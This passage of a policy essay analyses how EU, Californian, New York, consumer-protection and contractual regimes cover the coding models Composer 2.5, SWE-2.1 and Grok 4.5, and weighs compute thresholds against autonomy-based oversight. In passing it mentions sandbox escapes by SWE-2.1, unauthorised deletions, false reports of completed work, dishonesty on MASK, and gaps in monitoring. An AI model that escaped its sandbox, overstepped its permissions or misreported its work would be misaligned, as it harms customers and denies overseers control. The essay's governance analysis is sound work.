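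Cursor would therefore have become a provider after adding about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to Kimi K2.5. The share Cursor published implies that it added 17 times as many. Even if that share greatly overstates the number of operations, Cursor is very probably the provider of Composer 2.5 in Europe. Selling the model only inside its own editor doesn't exempt Cursor, because the Act considers a model to be on the market when its provider sells a product containing it.

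A company that modifies an existing model has duties only for what it changed. Outsiders know least about the part of Composer 2.5 that Cursor changed. The EU's form for the public summary includes a question about whether the company trained on user data, and Cursor did not say in its launch announcement for Composer 2.5 whether it had.

It is less clear whether Cognition counts as a provider. If Moonshot trained K3 on about 31 trillion tokens, Cognition would need nearly eight trillion tokens of its own reinforcement learning to become one. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, that is 78 million attempts, more than all the sandboxes Moonshot created for K3. Cognition probably used fewer tokens, but it hasn't published a figure.

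If a company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ operations when the base model counts as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. For SWE-2.1, the higher limit would correspond to about 40 million attempts of the same length.

The lower fallback limit can lead to odd results. Cognition could have full provider duties for SWE-2 Flash if it can't estimate the base model's training compute, but none if it can. It trained the model on "a few trillion" tokens of selected text before reinforcement learning. With 12 billion active parameters, mid-training on three trillion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, over six times the fallback limit. Under the ordinary rule, the same mid-training would make Cognition a provider only if the base model had learned from fewer than nine trillion tokens.

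### Systemic risk and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, counting all the training that improved the model before release. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The provider must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

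By Cursor's figures, Composer 2.5 is well above this threshold. It would fall below only if Cursor's share overstated its operations more than eightfold. That is possible if the figure measures chip time, but the presumption probably applies. The lack of published refusal tests for Composer doesn't prove a violation, because a provider can give its evaluations to the Commission without publishing them.

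For SWE-2.1, Moonshot probably has these duties as the provider of K3, if it offers K3 in Europe. An open licence would normally exempt it from some documentation, but not if the model has systemic risk. If Cognition's training used less than a third of the compute used to train K3, Cognition would have no separate duty to evaluate SWE-2.1 as a model. That would leave an important gap, because Moonshot can't test the hacking skills that Cognition's training added.

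European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a legal news service, that the AI Office could also designate models based on their capabilities, not only their compute. He cited DeepSeek as evidence that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. A designation could bring in a model below the 10²⁵ compute threshold, but someone would first have to identify the model as a candidate.

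Grok 4.5 is a simpler case, because xAI published an EU training summary for it and so accepted the role of provider. Its training compute is undisclosed but very probably exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In 2025 xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the rules on systemic risk. It didn't sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. Neither Cursor nor Cognition appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

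The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changes little for these models. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties apply to uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it writes code, although a product built with it may be.

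### California and New York set a higher threshold

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to foundation models, a category similar to Europe's general-purpose models, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report by the time it is released and report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

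The statute focuses on catastrophic risks. According to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the law defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The deletion of PocketOS's database would fall far below this threshold.

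Further training counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold, including reinforcement learning applied to an earlier model. But the definition of a frontier developer seems to require that the developer itself used that much compute. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model exceeds the threshold, but neither company has used 10²⁶ operations. On a strict reading, neither has to report on the model. But a court could attribute the total to the second company, since it made the model that exceeded the threshold.

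This ambiguity doesn't affect Composer 2.5 or SWE-2.1 yet. Even on the high estimate, Composer's total compute is 40% of the threshold. For SWE-2.1 to reach 10²⁶ from a base of about 2 × 10²⁵, Cognition would have had to train on nearly 100 trillion tokens of attempts. Neither company's revenue matters while its models stay below the compute threshold. If Cognition crosses it, the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's figure, so its rapid growth in 2026 would count only from January 2027.

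SB 53 could cover Grok 4.5. SpaceX easily meets the revenue test, and xAI states that its framework complies with the law, which suggests that it expects some of its models to qualify. If Grok 4.5 qualifies, the law required a report no later than its release, but the model card appeared six days afterward. SpaceXAI may have published the required information elsewhere by the release date, and outsiders can't tell whether the deadline applied without a compute figure.

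New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with the governor, it uses nearly the same compute and revenue tests as California's law, but developers have to report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days.

The bill that the legislature first passed would also have covered a model made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Such a clause can reach companies that copy skills cheaply, but a regulator would have to prove the copying. Anthropic has alleged such copying in Kimi's case but has not yet proved it.

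### Fewer frontier models reach 10²⁶ than outsiders assumed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

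If that is right, a developer can release one of the world's most capable models without triggering California's requirement for a transparency report. The developer may still need a safety framework if another of its models crossed the threshold. But a company whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties under SB 53.

The European threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers most of these models. Better training methods will weaken it too. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* that its new methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. At that rate, a developer using them could match a K2-style model trained with 10²⁶ operations with only 4 × 10²⁵.

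Kaplan's statement is also a reason not to assume that SpaceXAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4.5 just because it has huge data centres. Similar assumptions about Claude turned out to be wrong. Anthropic has an interest in how governments set thresholds, but it is also the best source on its own training runs.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definition.

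### Rules that apply at any size

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems for public use to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. The law has no compute threshold, and it applies to retraining or fine-tuning an existing model if that materially changes how the system performs. It therefore appears to cover Composer 2.5 and SWE-2.1, even though SB 53 doesn't.

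AB 2013 disclosures may not contain much detail. xAI's disclosure, attached to its safety framework, lists "data from users" and purchased or licensed datasets, and gives the size as "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens". It covers models up to Grok 4.1, which predate xAI's partnership with Cursor. A similar summary of Composer could confirm that Cursor trained on user sessions without revealing how many it used or how they affected the reward.

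Consumer-protection law also applies no matter how much compute went into a model, and the FTC can use it against false claims about what an AI product can do. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

The FTC could apply the same principle to Cognition if it claimed safeguards that SWE-2.1 didn't have, or to SpaceXAI if its statements about Grok 4.7's refusals were false. The principle is less useful when a company makes no claims about safety, because the FTC has less to check, although a practice that causes substantial harm can still be unfair. Data-protection law also applies to these companies when sessions contain personal data, but it doesn't require them to test a model's hacking skills.

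### xAI has a framework, and Cognition names none

xAI's framework applies to "xAI's AI models, such as Grok". Those words cover Grok 4.5, even though Cursor helped train it. They don't clearly cover Composer 2.5, which Cursor released before it belonged to SpaceX. The framework dates from December 2025 and doesn't say whether it extends to models from companies that SpaceX bought later.

Its commitments are also fairly weak for a coding agent. They allow a model's release only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lies in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test that pressures models to be dishonest.

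xAI set no numerical limit for hacking. It relied on ordinary refusal training because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional, and it promised to reassess this for future releases. That assessment is no longer enough given Grok 4.5's later CyberGym score, although the score doesn't show that the model outperforms professionals. xAI's framework promises continued testing against prompt injection, but it sets no limit for unauthorised deletions or false reports of completed work, which a Cursor customer is more likely to encounter.

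xAI also leaves itself a good deal of discretion. It writes that it "may publish" benchmark results and reviews of its compliance, and may redact them. SB 53 makes the framework more than a voluntary promise for models the law covers, since a large developer must follow what it has published. Clear limits are easier to enforce, so the law gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

Cognition doesn't name a safety framework in its announcements of the SWE models, and SB 53 probably doesn't require one. Cognition took precautions with its latest models, but without published rules, outsiders can't know what test result would make it delay or withhold a model, or whether it would make the same choice if a competitor had just released something better.

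### Duties in licences and cloud contracts

Private contracts cover some models that the laws don't, but their main purpose is commercial. Kimi K3's licence is stricter than those of earlier Kimi models. Willison (2026) quotes a new clause that requires a "Model as a Service" business to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. According to 许, the licence also still requires large products to display the model's name, as earlier licences did.

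Cognition's revenue is far above the limits for both conditions. It would need a separate agreement with Moonshot if selling SWE-2.1 inside Devin counts as a model service under the licence's definition. The two public conditions protect Moonshot's revenue and brand but don't require safety tests, though Moonshot could demand them in a separate agreement.

Cloud providers generally forbid customers to break the law or attack other systems. Such a rule could cover both an agent that escapes its sandbox to attack another computer and the person using that agent. It also lets the provider cut off the customer quickly. But providers usually act after something has gone wrong, in response to suspicious traffic or a complaint. They don't normally ask for a model's test results before letting a company train or sell it.

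### Coverage by model

The table applies each regime as of December 2026, using the estimates above.

| Regime | Composer 2.5 | SWE-2.1 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Covered: Cursor very probably added more than a third of the base's compute | Unclear: Cognition's added compute is undisclosed, but probably below a third | Covered: xAI published the EU summary as provider |
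| EU duties for systemic risk | Unclear: probably above 10²⁵, but Cursor may have measured chip time | Unclear: K3 probably exceeds 10²⁵, but the duties may fall only on Moonshot | Unclear: compute undisclosed, though very probably above 10²⁵ |
| California SB 53 | Not covered: about 4 × 10²⁵ at most, on Cursor's figures | Not covered: almost certainly below 10²⁶ | Unclear: SpaceX meets the revenue test, but the compute is undisclosed |
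| New York RAISE Act | Not covered: not in force, and compute too low | Not covered: not in force, and compute too low | Not covered: not in force until January 2027; unclear after that |
| California AB 2013 | Covered: applies to substantial retraining at any size | Covered: same reason | Covered: public generative AI system |
| FTC consumer protection | Covered: applies to Cursor's claims and practices | Covered: applies to Cognition's claims and practices | Covered: applies to SpaceXAI's claims and practices |
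| xAI's safety framework | Unclear: the text doesn't mention models from acquired companies | Not covered: Cognition is a separate company | Covered: it is a Grok model |

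## Should oversight follow what a model can do or how freely it acts?

Legal thresholds for training compute roughly indicate a model's capability, meaning what it can achieve in tests. They don't account for deployment autonomy, meaning how long an agent works, what it is allowed to change, and how little a person reviews its actions.

A model's capability and its freedom to act can differ widely. Suppose a programmer asks one of the world's strongest models, in a chat window with no tools, why her shop's checkout is slow. The model may know how to break into the shop's server, but it can only write an answer, and she decides what to do with it. If her colleague gives a much weaker agent access to the live database to clean up old records overnight, that agent could delete every order before anybody notices.

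For accidents like this, the expected number per night is

n · e · (1 − r)

where n is the number of actions that could do serious damage, e is the chance that each one is a mistake, and r is the share of mistakes that a reviewer stops. If the weak agent runs 200 risky commands a night, gets one in 10,000 badly wrong and has no reviewer, the shop can expect an accident about every 50 nights. A model that makes a fifth as many mistakes would stretch that to 250 nights. A reviewer who stops 90% of the mistakes would stretch it to 500, even with the weak model.

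Capability matters more than autonomy when the user intends harm. A criminal may check every step his agent takes, and his supervision makes the attack more effective.

### How much freedom users give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude. It examines whole sessions in Claude Code and 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls from customers who build their own products on Claude. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

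The typical turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models were released, so users' growing trust and changes to the product probably explain part of it.

Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that someone was watching that turn. In the other 91% of turns, the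 user may have been satisfied with the work or may not have been watching.

A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the customers' tool calls. The true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. People were less involved in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%). Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but at that rate an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day would take eight irreversible actions daily.

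These turns are short compared with the tasks models can complete in tests. The evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Turn lengths and METR's estimates aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. The gap still suggests that users could give agents more freedom than they did in early 2026.

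Cognition now sells agents with that freedom. Shao reports that its Devin Bots, introduced in November 2026, manage teams of Devin agents on projects that last days or weeks. When asked for an Android version of an iPhone app, a Bot divides the work among its agents and updates the new app as the original changes. It contacts people when it is stuck or needs a decision. A two-week project lasts about 450 times as long as a 45-minute turn, but it can include many pauses and questions. The hours a Bot works between human inputs would be a better measure of its autonomy than the length of its projects.

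The four main proposals for oversight would treat such an agent very differently. Suppose an application company makes one by further training an open-weight model, and the online shop uses it to replace its payment system. For ten days the agent edits the shop's code, runs the tests and puts its changes on the live site, messaging the programmer only when it gets stuck.

### Regulating models above a threshold

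The application company can test the agent's hacking skills before release, while the shop can't. This is a good reason to put duties on the developer and to base them on capability. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes a practical case for using training compute to trigger those duties. Among models of the same type, compute correlates strongly with capability. It is also fairly easy to define and verify, and small developers would be exempt because they can't afford the largest training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could use a planned training run to predict roughly how capable the next model would be, and prepare for it.

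A rule can also refer to capabilities directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers decide in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model helps. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal standards body define frontier models by their capabilities, with a definition that could change as models improve.

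Capability also affects how well other protections work. The sandbox escapes by Cognition's SWE-2.1 suggest that a sandbox or permission system that contains one model may fail to contain a more capable one.

In the shop's case, the application company would have to test the agent for dangerous skills, add safeguards and protect the model from theft. But capability tests don't measure the permissions a customer grants, so the agent would get the same score whether the shop let it only read the code or gave it the key to the live database. Testers could reveal some careless behaviour by giving the agent realistic tools and a decoy database, but they can't reproduce every customer's systems.

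Rules based on training measurements can also miss differences in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on measures such as pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. The proposal sensibly links capability to oversight, but Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 would therefore have the same pretraining loss as Kimi K3, their shared base, even though SWE-2.1 is far better at attacking software.

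Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, which also weakens the case for compute thresholds. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that this is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply to the post notes that the strongest Claude models may have used more.

### Scaling duties to autonomy and access

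Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the shop's agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Help when the programmer asks, and leave the planning to her |
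| 2 | Collaborator | Share the planning and the work; she can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Lead the work and ask for her advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Work alone, but ask her when it is stuck or before agreed actions |
| 5 | Observer | Make every decision; she can only read the log or switch it off |

The shop's agent is at autonomy level 4, and Shao's description puts Devin Bots at about the same level. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's tools and permissions separately, as its "agency". An agent that can use only a calculator is fairly harmless even if it runs all day without supervision. A rule for coding agents therefore needs to consider both their access and their autonomy level.

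*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as an example that can support regulation. It adopts the five levels for agents and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Signé and Yee Amezaga, in *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, likewise want oversight to focus on what a system did, why it had permission and who is responsible. Official Chinese guidance from May 2026 bars agents from exceeding their users' authorisation, according to 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), which adds that an agent should never pass on more permissions than it holds. That principle would suit a Bot that assigns work to other agents.

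Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The company behind the application would submit the agent to an outside body, with evidence that it stays within its level. A new tool or environment would require renewal, though minor updates could get a faster review. Reviewers would struggle to keep up with a model that changes every five hours, even with the faster process.

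One objection to basing oversight on autonomy is that the developer only partly controls how freely an agent acts. Anthropic's study concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine an agent's autonomy. The shop chose to hand over the key to its live site, and its programmer can approve everything without looking. But the application company chooses the default settings, the longest permitted run and the actions that always need confirmation. A law could make the company responsible for those choices and the customer responsible for the keys it hands over.

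Autonomy is also hard to audit. Feng and colleagues suggest letting an agent attempt tasks with no help, then adding help until it succeeds, and setting its autonomy level by how much help it needed. This procedure could misjudge the most worrying agents. A weak agent that never asks permission might need a lot of help to succeed, so it would get a low level even though its maker designed it to run unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar confusion of autonomy with capability in most evaluations of autonomy, which rely on capability benchmarks.

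Records of real use would be more reliable. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined usage records from Claude Code with GitHub data to study how long agents work between human inputs, which shows that a company other than the developer can measure this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish figures on how well they oversee the agents on their own systems, and that outside evaluators check those figures. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the figures for August. Automated monitors covered all agent activity and blocked 0.002% of it, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week. One internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at once, so people could check only a tiny part of the work.

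An application company could publish the same figures for its customers' sessions. Readers would learn little from them without also knowing what share of harmful actions the monitors miss. Outsiders could estimate that share by planting known examples of harmful actions.

Anthropic advises against laws that require a person to approve every action, because they would slow work down without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a coding agent, but its approval data support the conclusion. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless actions will probably stop reading them. In the shop's case, a better rule would require confirmation for a few actions, such as deleting customer records, and let the programmer stop the agent at any time.

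Rules based on an agent's autonomy would do little to stop a criminal who works closely with a capable agent. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that an agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval may be as risky as one that needs no approval.

### Regulating the company as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. As an example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to disclose its safety tests, appoint a chief risk officer or hire independent auditors.

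Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A medicine usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison suits a company that keeps updating its agent and stores its customers' sessions. The theft of Cursor's traces, for instance, had nothing to do with any model's properties. They also point out that many small models working together can be dangerous even if each falls below a compute threshold. A Bot that directs a team of agents is such a system.

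Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or uses. It would also report major decisions between those dates. Cursor wouldn't have to decide which of its many checkpoints needed a separate report.

This law would almost certainly apply to the shop's agent if SpaceX had made it, but it wouldn't apply if an independent company with a research budget of $300 million had made the same agent with the same permissions. Companies that build on an open-weight model are more likely to fall outside the law, because another company has already paid for the most expensive training. The law may or may not cover Cognition, since its annualised revenue passed $1 billion only in September 2026.

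A coding company might also claim that its research is too narrow for the suggested definition, which covers work on models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. Cognition would find this hard to argue because it attributes much of SWE-2.1's improvement in coding to "targeting general intelligence" and long tasks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier. They suggest that a separate set of company-wide rules might work if only a few companies have those abilities. Application companies that train large agents may still be few enough for such rules. Lowering the $1 billion limit for everyone would cover more of these companies, but it would also burden start-ups and stretch regulators' limited expertise.

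A self-regulatory organisation would have the same boundary problem. Lawfare describes a proposal for such a body to make binding rules for all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the courts. It also reports that the US executive branch is considering the idea. Whether the rules applied to the shop's agent would depend on whether its maker counted as a frontier developer.

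### Relying on liability, security and contracts

For a specialised tool, new rules may be unnecessary if customers can control what it does. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argues that ordinary software engineering already addresses several worries about agents, arguably better than the law controls a human agent. Riedl points to client-server systems, in which one program sends requests and another accepts or rejects them. For example, a shop that forbids refunds above $100 can only discipline an employee after he issues one, but its server can reject an agent's request for the same refund.

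In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports a market-driven approach more generally. He agrees with Ball, who also co-wrote the company-based proposal, that governments can avoid heavy intervention where market forces shape both AI and its safeguards. But he thinks Ball's private governance proposal has limits when AI is transformative or is developed outside a normal market.

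Under this approach, the shop and its cloud provider would rely on precautions such as narrow permissions and separate backups, which could have limited the database accidents of 2026. The application company would have to take reasonable care and pay for damage its negligence caused, and nobody would need to define a frontier model.

A company becomes liable only after harm occurs, although the fear of a lawsuit can make it careful beforehand. That fear is weaker when a contract limits what a customer can recover. If the application company caps damages at the previous year's fees, as Anthropic does for most claims, a shop that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, even if it lost $200,000 in orders.

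The company may also blame the customer. Amazon attributed an incident involving its coding tool, Kiro, to user error in approving the tool's actions, according to *AI 157 Burn the Boats*. If courts accept this argument, people who turn on automatic approval could be liable for most of the damage from an agent's mistakes.

Contracts also give little protection to outsiders, such as a shopper whose address the agent exposes or a company that a criminal uses the agent to attack. These outsiders might sue, but a start-up may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a large attack. Customers can't easily detect dangerous tendencies that a model acquired in training, but they could negotiate better contracts if developers had to publish their test results.

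### Are specialised agents still less capable?

The case for leaving oversight of specialised tools to contracts is strongest when the tools can't do much harm, as with an autocomplete model that suggests a few lines. SWE-2.1 isn't that harmless, as the following scores from Cognition's announcement show.

| Test | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
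| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 | 65.0 |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5 | 54.9 | 58.1 | 68.8 | 73.1 |

SWE-2.1 comes close to Google's Gemini 4 Neon on all three tests but is far behind the OpenAI and Anthropic models on two. FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark, and the comparison leaves out the strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, SWE-2.1 is close enough to leading models, and good enough at hacking, that its specialisation is no reason to assume it is harmless.

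Autonomy can also increase what a model achieves. When Cognition tested SWE-2.1 on attacking software, each doubling of the running time added about the same number of solved tasks. The measurements stop at six hours, and the trend may not continue for ten days. But a two-hour capability test could still underestimate an agent that customers leave running all week, so evaluators should test it for as long as customers can run it, and with the same kinds of permissions.
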